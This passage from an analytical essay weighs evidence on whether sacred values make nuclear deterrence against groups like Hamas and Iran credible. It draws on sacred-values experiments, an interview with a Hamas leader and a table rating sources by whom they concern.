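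Ron Rosenbaum has suggested that Israel might destroy the holy places of Islam. Such a threat against something sacred would probably anger Muslims who had no part in the conflict. But sacred values can also restrain an attacker. Ginges and colleagues note that people can trade one sacred value against another, and a nuclear attack on Israel could kill many Palestinians and endanger the mosques of Jerusalem.

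The experiments measured how people felt about hypothetical deals, and their answers had no consequences for them. The experiments did not test whether the same people would join an attack that they expected to bring nuclear retaliation. Anger at an offer also does not show that someone would ignore a threat, since people can be angry and afraid at the same time.

Leaders may also differ from their followers, so Scott Atran and Robert Axelrod interviewed some leaders for *Reframing Sacred Values* to compare the two. In a 2009 New York Times article, Atran and Jeremy Ginges wrote that Mousa Abu Marzook, a deputy leader of Hamas, rejected a deal without a right of return and grew angry when they added American aid to it. He was more receptive to an Israeli apology, though only as a beginning. His answers resembled those of the absolutists in the surveys, but politicians are also bargaining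 when they talk to foreign researchers.

Israelis have sacred values too. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* reports that when young Israeli Jews thought about threats to their existence, their support for violence was based more on a sense of justice than on what violence would achieve. This fits the earlier evidence that a desire for revenge makes threats of retaliation more believable.

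### Leaders, followers and organisations

The evidence in this table concerns different people, and only some of them could order a nuclear attack.

| Evidence | Whom it concerns | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sermons and boasts | Leaders addressing an audience | Weak, because cautious leaders also make them |
| China's conduct in 1969 and Iran's in 1988 and 2023–25 | Leaders under threat | Moderate, but there are few cases |
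| Assessments by Israeli and American officials | Iran's leaders before 2026 | Moderate, though the officials had policies to defend |
| Hezbollah's restraint between wars | An organisation | Moderate, since it also had other reasons for restraint |
| Minutes of Hamas meetings | An organisation's leaders | Strong on how they planned, weaker on how they saw the cost |
| Sacred-values experiments | Mostly followers | Strong on anger at peace deals, weak on response to threats |

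The most carefully controlled evidence therefore comes from followers, the people furthest from a nuclear decision. Their beliefs matter a great deal to a group that needs volunteers for suicide attacks, but less to a government with missiles, which needs only a few leaders willing to give the order and enough officers willing to obey it.
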